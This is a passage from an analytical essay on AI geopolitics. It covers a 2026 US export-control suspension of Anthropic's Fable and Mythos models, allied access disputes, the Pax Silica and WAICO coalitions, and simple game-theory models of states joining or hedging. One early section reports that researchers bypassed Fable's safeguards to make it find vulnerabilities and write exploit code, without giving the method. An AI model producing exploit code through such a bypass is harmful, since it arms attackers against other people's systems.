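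The government stretched both the definition of controlled technology and its rules about foreign military intelligence. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to the model's weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that giving someone remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the government control remote access. It had also never used the military intelligence rules to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

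An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The suit might have succeeded, but it would have given a foreign hospital little protection, because the order took effect within hours and lawsuits usually take months.

### Washington's reasons

The government had a serious reason to move quickly. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, officials could reasonably fear that a public product now offered hacking skills that Anthropic had restricted to a few partners. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for finding a risk.

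According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Concern about China may also have been a motive. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* cites a Semafor report that officials were worried about a China-linked entity gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic says the administration never mentioned this when discussing the controls.

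The technical case looks weaker in hindsight. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the bypass had not made Fable uniquely dangerous.

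Even if the government was right to act fast, it is hard to see why it singled out foreigners. A bypass works as well for an American hacker as for a foreign one, but the order would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans if it could have told them apart from foreigners. The order also covered British staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the release.

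### Allies ask for an exception

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. This was one unnamed source, but no British exemption followed. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any relaxation would more likely apply to the whole world, as it later did for Fable.

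The Next Web describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers whose tools stopped without warning. Fable had been available for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The same order after three years of use would have done far more damage.

European institutions lost access to Mythos, or the prospect of it. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the model to the EU for use by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies the order cut off, but also describes ENISA's access as still under discussion days earlier. ENISA may therefore never have used the model. Brussels then had to negotiate with the White House, because Anthropic could no longer decide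 who got access.

The G7 summit in France opened three days after the order. Amodei used it to promote his coalition of democracies, while several of the governments he hoped would join were trying to regain access to his company's models. Diplomats told Reuters that leaders were considering exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that some leaders had raised the idea with Lutnick at the opening dinner, and that the partners might be countries or companies.

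The leaders did not adopt the scheme. In their joint statement, they promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). President Macron said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when important systems depend on a single provider.

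A trusted-partner scheme could have been a modest version of the entente's carrot. The leaders discussed who might get access, but there is no report that they settled what partners would have to do in return or whether Washington could remove them without notice. Without rules on removal, a partner's access would have been little more secure than Britain's was on 11 June.

### Americans first

Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" on 26 June, when he exempted some organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. More than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American, regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

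On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable became available worldwide again the next day, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. It had also agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos remained available only to approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still asking the government to restore access for its international Glasswing partners.

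Foreign companies waited less than three weeks for the public model, but foreign cyber defenders waited longer for the stronger one. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations they admitted to their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The White House called the arrangement voluntary. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that allies argued about the issue informally in the corridors of that month's summit in Ankara.

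In September, Anthropic limited its new Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The White House also asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The government had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

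Washington had a reasonable motive for going first, since a model that finds flaws in everyone's software is most useful to whoever patches first. But allies also have power grids and banks to patch. If members of an entente expected the mutual defence Amodei proposes, they would presumably want such a model at the same time as American companies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust everyone would need in a shared emergency.

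### Plans for self-reliance

European officials immediately said that Europe had to depend less on American AI. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". French politicians urged more support for Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argued that an American "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. It recommended that Europe add computing power, attract engineers from abroad, and conduct frontier research.

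The French AI and Digital Council's full note gives smaller precedents. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. A French judge at the International Criminal Court, whom the United States sanctioned in 2025, can no longer use American digital services. In both cases Washington had a specific target, but in June it cut off allies without accusing them of anything.

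Much of the money that commentators mention predates the order or has yet to be spent. Britain had already set up its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, the former acting US commerce secretary Kerry (2026) counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, but as evidence of an existing trend. The German Marshall Fund points to the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package and the EU's next long-term budget, both plans for future spending.

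European intelligence agencies have made more concrete decisions. France's domestic service announced in June that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product, and its German counterpart has also changed suppliers. These purchases are of data analysis software and don't give Europe a frontier model. It is also unclear whether the shutdown caused them. The German Marshall Fund considers full technological sovereignty unachievable and expects Europe to move national security data to its own systems while businesses keep using American technology.

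Distrust could still outlast the order. Kerry was in office in 2013 when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, and he recalls that President Obama alarmed foreigners by assuring Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens. The administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners. Even so, the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry thinks the June order likewise treated allies as adversaries and will encourage them to act like adversaries.

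The comparison supports Kerry's view of distrust, but it less clearly supports Kerry's view of how distrustful allies act. Europeans sued and regulated American technology companies after 2013 but kept using their products. In the repeated game, this amounts to withdrawing only a small share of their support, which would have been a weak deterrent.

### What nineteen days can prove

In June, the United States had no entente promise to keep, since no government had traded its political support for access to Fable. The United States also still needed its allies' chipmaking equipment and their help with export controls, so the episode doesn't show whether superiority would make it less willing to share.

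The cost of sharing changed, at least as Washington saw it. With *v* at 10 and *δ* at 0.8, the coalition in the game stops sharing once *c* rises above 8. Officials who believed a public model had become a cyberweapon might well have put the cost higher. An entente treaty would probably permit a suspension in such an emergency. A similar order could then be lawful, and courted states would have to worry about who gets to declare an emergency.

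The episode gives little reason to expect that the coalition would keep its promise. One government decided alone, on unpublished evidence, and treated British and Chinese users alike. Kerry counts 24 governments that had joined the Pax Silica declaration, but membership made no difference. If close allies with intelligence ties and important chip industries could not get an exception, a courted state with neither should not expect one.

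More hopefully, public pressure may partly explain why the government gave way within three weeks, since customers, security experts and allied leaders had all objected. But the known terms of the settlement consist of better safeguards and promises from Anthropic to Washington, so it is hard to tell whether allied anger had much influence. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that other countries might take the order as a reason not to build their future on American AI, which would seriously harm an entente even after access returned.

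Better rules could limit the damage next time. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after thirty days unless the government produced new evidence. The Atlantic Council concedes that a statute can't stop a future administration from acting differently, but the statute would give courts a clear standard to enforce. But a thirty-day limit would not have shortened a nineteen-day shutdown, and the proposal would give foreign governments no rights.

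An entente could extend the same rules to its partners, so that every affected government received the written finding and could challenge it. The transatlantic working group that the German Marshall Fund has proposed would give European governments, at least, a place to do so. The coalition could also promise to keep its previous generation of models running during any suspension. Older models stayed available in June because the order did not cover them, and that probably helped most foreign customers more than a right of appeal would have.

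## Will courted states join, keep both options or turn to China?

Governments that watched the United States cut off its closest allies in June 2026 have reason to discount whatever an entente offers them. Whether they join anyway depends on what they can get elsewhere. In a simple model, a state joins if *pB* − *C* ≥ *O*, where *B* is the value of the coalition's benefits, *p* is the chance that access to them lasts, *C* is the burden of the conditions and *O* is the value of the state's best alternative.

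Suppose the benefits are worth 10, access has a 90 percent chance of lasting (*p* = 0.9), the burden of the conditions is 3 and the outside option (*O*) is worth 4. Joining is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, so the state joins. If *p* falls to 0.6, joining is worth only 3 and the state refuses. It also refuses if *p* stays at 0.9 but *O* rises to 7, perhaps because free Chinese models have improved.

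With *B*, *C* and *O* at their original values, the state changes its mind when *p* drops below 0.7. If the coalition damaged its reputation and *p* fell to 0.6, it could still win the state back by raising *B* to about 11.7 or by cutting *C* to 2. Cutting *C*, which means asking less of the state, may well be easier for the coalition than raising *B*.

### Why states would rather have both

Economists call a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Cartels often fail the first condition because members limit their output to keep prices high, while a firm that leaves can sell as much as it likes at those prices.

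An entente has a similar weakness. If most countries refuse Chinese AI, Chinese suppliers have good reason to offer better terms to those that still buy it, so each new member may make staying out more attractive to the remaining states. But the entente's benefits give those states a reason to join, as long as only members can get them. An entente should therefore hold together better if it offers early access to the best models than if it offers medicines or chips that anyone can buy.

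Many states would prefer to deal with both sides, but the test assumes that a state is either in or out. In the first example, membership is worth 6 and the outside option 4. Suppose that having both is worth 8. This is less than their sum because the two overlap, since a hospital doesn't need two systems to read the same X-rays. It is more than membership alone because a second supplier helps the hospital negotiate a lower price and gives it a replacement if the first one cuts it off. The state then hedges, meaning that it keeps both suppliers, unless the coalition stops it.

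The coalition could threaten to expel any member that also joins a rival group. Let *e* be the chance that it carries out the threat. An expelled state falls back on its outside option of 4, so hedging is worth 8(1 − *e*) + 4*e*, or 8 − 4*e*. This exceeds the 6 from exclusive membership when *e* is below one half, so governments that think the coalition probably won't expel them will ignore the threat.

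A believable threat can also drive states away. A state with an outside option of 7 might want to belong to both groups, but it would choose China if it had to pick one. The coalition would gain the first state's full commitment but lose the second state entirely, so exclusivity is worth demanding only if there are enough states of the first kind.

### Pax Silica and its members

Pax Silica is probably the closest existing arrangement to an entente. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that seven governments, including the United Kingdom, signed the pact's declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. India signed in New Delhi in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

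The declaration had 24 signatories by the end of a second summit in June 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, list the ten that joined there: five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), and Kazakhstan. They joined while the suspension of Anthropic's models was still in force. This suggests that the suspension did not frighten governments away from American-led groups altogether, although the declaration is non-binding and commits them to very little.

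The membership is very different from Amodei's coalition of democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies whose voters can't replace their rulers, Kazakhstan's government is authoritarian, and El Salvador has abolished presidential term limits. Amodei would also welcome less aligned states, but only if they gave up AI-powered repression. The United States seems to have looked mainly for states with something useful to AI production or trade. The Netherlands makes lithography machines, Kazakhstan has minerals and uranium, and Panama controls a major shipping route.

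The United States and 34 other countries also signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement at the June summit. The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, gives the signatories' shared values as "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law" and does not mention democracy or human rights. The signatories favour light regulation and plan to research energy and chips together, expand access to computing power, and "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", which could make some of them suppliers as well as customers.

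Pax Silica's own benefits are modest so far. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. A scheme called Pax Pass would speed members' shipments of AI goods through Panama by approving and checking the cargo in advance, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The State Department expects to fund three agreements to build the shipping platform, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, Tanner and colleagues report. That is at most $150 million in total, for customs and cargo tracking. None of this resembles the vaccines and rising incomes in Amodei's essay or guarantees members access to a frontier model.

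Pax Silica has a low *B* and a very low *C* in the inequality, which explains how it could grow from seven signatories to 24 in half a year. For the same reason, its growth is weak evidence of how many states would accept the heavier conditions of a real entente.

### What China offers

China's rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is formally more ambitious. It is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, founded by a signed agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the states that signed on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. Fudan University (2026) reports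 that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, bringing the total to at least 36.

Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran had no real choice, because they are under American sanctions and can't expect an invitation to Pax Silica. The signatures of Brazil and Indonesia are more worrying for the entente. Both are among the world's largest democracies, and a coalition that wanted to promote democracy would presumably want them early. But signing doesn't mean that they have turned to China, since nothing suggests that WAICO's members have to give up American chips or models.

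The day after the first signing, Xi Jinping announced that China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU, and set up centres for AI applications with regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) gives the full list. The training places come to 1,000 a year, or fewer than ten per country if shared evenly among more than a hundred developing countries.

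The open-weight models are worth far more. In his speech, Xi encouraged open-source AI and sharing, and said that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance, as Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*. In September he proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports more than 10 billion total downloads of Chinese open models. The models are clearly popular, although downloads are a poor measure of users because one developer's software may fetch the same model many times.

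China also gains from asking for little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a powerful network of allies. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), which carries the AP report, adds that this gives power to the "swing countries" between them.

### Kazakhstan signs twice

Kazakhstan has used that power more openly than any other country. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and attended the signing of the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both.

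Both sides have reasons to court Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025. It supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. A Kazakh company also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. In 2026 the government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion.

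Kazakhstan has long tried to keep practical relations with competing powers, an approach it calls multi-vector foreign policy. This makes sense for a country that borders both Russia and China. It hopes to get technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain from Pax Silica, and a voice in setting regional and global standards from WAICO. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press, "We don't want this binary choice."

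### A letter telling partners to choose

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that membership of Pax Silica could be incompatible with joining a competing initiative. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The drafters do not name China. Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, described the penalty as exclusion from the American coalition. China replied that forcing countries to choose would hold back progress everywhere.

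The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it. No outlet appears to have reported since then that it did. But the policy became public in October, when the State Department told the Associated Press that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for superintelligence. The word "substantively" lets officials overlook a mostly nominal membership, which may be what they wanted. Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups in late October, four months after it joined the first.

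Expelling Kazakhstan would be awkward for the United States, which created Pax Silica to secure minerals and energy. China has used its near-monopolies on critical minerals to retaliate in trade disputes. If expelled, Kazakhstan might keep selling uranium to American utilities, but it would have less reason to favour American partners in its next mine. Its leaders could therefore reasonably put *e* below one half. Argentina or Greece might take the same threat more seriously, because they have less that Washington urgently needs.

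The draft would also add to governments' obligations after they have signed. The statement they accepted in June covered investment and light regulation, and nothing in it obliges them to stay out of other organisations. Two months later, American officials were preparing to tell them that signing had committed them to more. Even if the demand is reasonable, a cautious government will remember that *C* can rise after it joins, just as it learned from the June suspension that *p* can fall.

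The Times of Central Asia suggests a better test, which is to ask what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether any of it affects a particular Pax Silica project. A seminar in Shanghai for Kazakh civil servants would not threaten a uranium contract, but giving Chinese engineers access to a data centre full of restricted Nvidia chips would threaten the coalition's interests. A rule against such access would protect most of what the coalition cares about, and hedging states could accept it.

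### What Israel, Qatar and the UAE signed

In November 2026 the United States tried something closer to that approach. At a Pax Silica meeting on the 15th, four days before a summit between Trump and Xi, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Al-Monitor's *Israel, UAE, Qatar sign US AI pact as Nvidia reels* (2026) highlights the three Middle Eastern signatories. Saudi Arabia, the other large Gulf buyer of chips, had joined neither the declaration nor Pax Silica.

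The signatories promised to protect technology that could give a hostile state military or intelligence advantages or economic leverage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They agreed on a common way to identify both. They also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules against "undue access, influence or control", as Times of Oman reports in *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Five working groups would put these commitments into practice, covering regulation, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs and security. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

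None of the ten is known to belong to WAICO. Kazakhstan was absent, but Germany, the Netherlands and the EU were too, so its absence doesn't prove that Washington excluded it. The declaration may still show how the coalition could discourage hedging without expelling anyone. It could give its best benefits to an inner group that accepts stricter security, and let other members keep their Chinese ties but receive a smaller share of the benefits. This would be easier to enforce than a general ban, because refusing to admit a state to the inner group causes much less conflict than expelling it from the coalition.

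### How good is the alternative?

A state's outside option depends heavily on whether it wants models or chips. Chinese models are very close to the best American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that, on 3 December, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI measured hacking and cyberdefence skills separately and found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

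A three-month delay in getting a newer model would make almost no difference to a ministry that wants to translate forms or a school that wants an AI tutor. For ordinary public services like these, a state that refuses the coalition gives up little more than convenience and slightly better quality. A delay of six or seven months might matter to a bank whose attackers have a newer model than its defenders. Access to the coalition's models is therefore most valuable for security, which is also where Washington has been slowest to share.

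These gaps may not last. Better defences against distillation and tighter chip controls have already helped delay one Chinese release. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how well a model handles Kazakh or Luganda. A developer who can adapt an older open model to a local language may prefer it to a newer closed one.

China has much less to offer than the United States to a state that wants large amounts of computing power. Tanner and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Huawei's chip output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. A government planning one of the world's largest data centres therefore has almost no alternative to US suppliers.

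Beijing might also weaken the outside option. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), a summary by the editors of ChinaTechNews, mentions in passing that China was considering restrictions on overseas access to its models. This report is thin and second-hand, and Xi proposed a BRICS open-source community a month later, which makes a general cutoff look unlikely for now. But China does have an incentive to restrict access, because as its models become more useful to foreign armies and rival companies, Chinese officials will worry about the same leaks that worry Americans.

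Such a restriction would do its harm slowly, because anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep running it. O would decline over the following year or two as newer closed models improved. Courted states would also learn that both suppliers can cut off access. Some would probably return to the coalition, and others would put more money into their own projects.

The United States could compete by releasing better open-weight models of its own. That would reduce China's influence over developers, but it would give the entente almost no leverage over governments, because a state could use the American models without joining. The entente would have to decide whether it mainly wants to draw foreign users away from Chinese AI or to gain leverage over their governments.

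### India and the Gulf states

India wants to build as much of its AI as it can itself. The American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 appealed to this aim by offering partners "sovereign AI technologies", while rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). India joined Pax Silica the same month. Sovereignty here means control over one's own AI, but a country that buys AI from a foreign supplier leaves much of that control abroad. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China either.

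India would be much harder to discipline than Kazakhstan. It has signed the San Francisco Declaration but, like the UAE, it also belongs to BRICS, and Xi wants BRICS to build an open-source AI community. If India took part, American officials would have to decide whether that counted as a competing initiative. They would probably find a reason to say it didn't, because a coalition meant to balance China would be much weaker without India. Smaller members would notice the difference in treatment.

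The Gulf states have money and energy, and they most need chips from abroad. This gives Washington leverage, and some Gulf AI companies have moved towards American partners to get them. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) calls the shift fragile. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecommunications networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, and that equipment is still running. The San Francisco Declaration covers communications infrastructure, so a strict reading could eventually require Qatar and the UAE to replace some of this equipment, which would be a far higher *C* than any they have faced so far.

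For now the two states combine American chips with Chinese networks, and they can add Chinese open models. Neither has to join WAICO to do so. Counting memberships therefore understates how much they hedge, and a rule that only forbids joining a rival organisation would leave most of their hedging untouched.

India and the Gulf states are also becoming technology suppliers. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Dhanani (2026) finds that their growing offers, along with China's, give Global South countries new choices and make American leadership harder. A government in East Africa might soon rent computing power from Abu Dhabi and take advice from Indian engineers. This would improve its outside option without moving it towards China. Washington would have less control than before, but it would keep some because Gulf data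 centres that use Nvidia chips still need American licences to get more of them.

### African developers

Individual developers, rather than foreign ministries, make much of the choice between American and Chinese AI. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Munga (2026) says that African developers choose a model for its affordability, its accessibility and the control it gives them. Many have turned to Chinese open-weight models, which they can adapt freely and run without paying a fee for each use.

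Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 150,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Google's models come second with 83,000. These figures are worldwide, and a derivative may be anything from a student's experiment to a national service, but Chinese developers seem to have made the models that others most like to build on.

Munga argues that these developers are "choosing what China offers", which is different from choosing China. Her best example is Sunflower, a Ugandan language model built on Qwen 3, a Chinese model. For newer work, its developer used Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train, but they fit on a phone and need less computing power to run. They also handle speech, which matters where many people can't read well. The developer switched to an American model for practical reasons and would presumably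 return to a Chinese one for similar reasons.

This is encouraging for American companies but less so for an entente. A Ugandan developer's use of Gemma doesn't commit Uganda to vote with the United States at the UN or cooperate on export controls. Nor can the Ugandan government easily promise that its developers will stop using Qwen, because it has no practical way to stop them downloading it. Most governments would be unable to keep such a promise if an entente demanded it.

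### The poorest countries

*The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* finds that Mauritius, South Africa, Nigeria, Rwanda, Kenya and Egypt lead Africa in preparing for and adopting AI, and that they attract a disproportionate share of both American and Chinese AI investment. These six countries have bargaining power and deal with both the United States and China.

Far fewer powers court countries like Chad or Malawi. By the inequality alone, the poorest countries should be the easiest to recruit, because their outside option is worth almost nothing. But *B* is also small for a country where most clinics lack reliable electricity and most people are offline, unless the coalition also pays for power lines and internet connections. The coalition has less reason to make the effort, too, because such a country has no chip industry and few of the minerals or ports that brought others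 into Pax Silica. It does have a vote in the UN General Assembly, equal to that of the United States.

China has understood the value of those votes better. A few dozen training places and a storm-warning system cost Beijing very little, and they may be the most concrete AI assistance anyone has promised a small, poor state. If the entente's members believe Amodei's argument that leaving such countries behind would be a moral failure, they could offer them more than China does at trivial expense. They might also do so without asking for exclusivity, since these countries could hardly breach it in any way that matters.

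### A part in making the rules

Courted states also want a say in how AI is governed. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little influence on how the technology is built, tested and governed. The UN's scientific panel similarly attributes the divide between countries to differences in their capacity to influence AI's development, as well as in their access to it. A state that received every benefit on the coalition's list could still object that it has too little influence.

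The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and invited all 193 member states. Its organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. In these, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. The result covers rich governments as well as poor ones, so it doesn't show what the Global South in particular wants. But it suggests that a coalition offering mainly safety rules would not address many governments' first priority. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, which is a demand for a higher *p*.

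Several people at a later Brookings discussion of the summit season were fairly hopeful about Geneva. More than one called it the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance, though others found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so anyone who wants lasting influence has to look elsewhere as well.

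WAICO offers founding members a place in a permanent organisation, which partly explains its appeal to a country like Kazakhstan. How much influence they will have is unclear. China proposed the organisation, which is based in Shanghai, and may expect members to endorse positions it has already taken, such as Xi's call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. If China controls the organisation, membership would be less valuable than it looks. But Pax Silica's later members signed a declaration that seven governments had already agreed, and in August American officials alone were drafting new conditions for them.

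Raha (2026), in *A New Matrix of Multilateralism Is Emerging*, sees this as part of a wider pattern in which Global South countries avoid rigid blocs and form separate partnerships for separate purposes. She advises Washington to work with them on shared interests instead of putting America first. The advice fits AI well, because the coalition could give its members influence without handing over chips or model weights. The San Francisco working groups would be a natural place to start. If a group has to decide which Chinese projects endanger the supply chain, Kazakhstan could reasonably ask to take part.

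## Would China accept the bargain?

China differs from the courted states because the coalition wants it to give up its own attempt to lead in AI. At the end of Amodei's 2024 plan, the isolated rival gives up that attempt in return for the benefits of AI and an end to the contest.

### Accept, race or disrupt

If China accepted, it would get new medicines and faster growth, and it could stop paying for an arms race it might lose. It would also be less likely to lose control of an AI system it had built in a hurry. This would appeal most to leaders who had already concluded they could not catch up.

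Chinese leaders have little reason to conclude that yet, because the best Chinese models are only about three months behind the best American ones on public sale. If China keeps racing, it stays independent and can still make a deal later. It doesn't have to win, since a close second place would probably protect it from domination. It can also hope that Washington will relax its controls without a bargain. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could export its H200 processors to China in return for a 25 percent fee on sales (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*).

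China could also disrupt the leader's projects by stealing models, corrupting training runs or, at the extreme, bombing data centres. This becomes more tempting if China falls too far behind to catch up but can still reach the coalition's machines. It could also race openly while it sabotages in secret.

### Why a good offer can fail

War is so costly that there is almost always a settlement both sides would prefer, yet states sometimes fight anyway. The political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). States hide or exaggerate their strength, so each side misjudges what the other would accept. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, which is the commitment problem again, this time between rivals.

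Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than another. It can promise to be generous, but once it is stronger it will have reason to demand more, and nobody can make it keep its word. The other state may attack early, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". In Fearon's account, both states understand each other's motives perfectly. The coalition could therefore face this problem even if its offer is sincere today.

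In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) shows that bargains of this kind break down when a large shift in power happens very quickly. In a made-up example of his model, China and the coalition divide something worth 1 each year, and both discount the future by 10 percent a year. A war would settle the division permanently and destroy 20 percent of the value. Each side has an even chance of winning today, but AI will raise the coalition's chance to 90 percent next year.

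If China fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 0.8, or 0.4 a year, which is worth 4 in total. An equal split would give each side 0.5 a year, worth 5, so both would prefer it to war. But from next year the coalition could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for less, and China could keep at most 0.28 a year. Even if the coalition gave China everything this year, waiting would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × (0.28 ÷ 0.1) = 3.52 to China. China therefore fights now, because it expects 4 from doing so.

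If the coalition's chance of winning rose only to 60 percent, China could keep up to 0.52 a year. Waiting would be worth up to 5.68, so China would wait. For very patient states, Powell's condition for war is *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *Δ* is the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the value that war destroys. With *Δ* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.2, the left side is 0.32, which is greater than 0.2, so the bargain fails. If war destroyed half the value, the left side would be 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so the bargain would hold.

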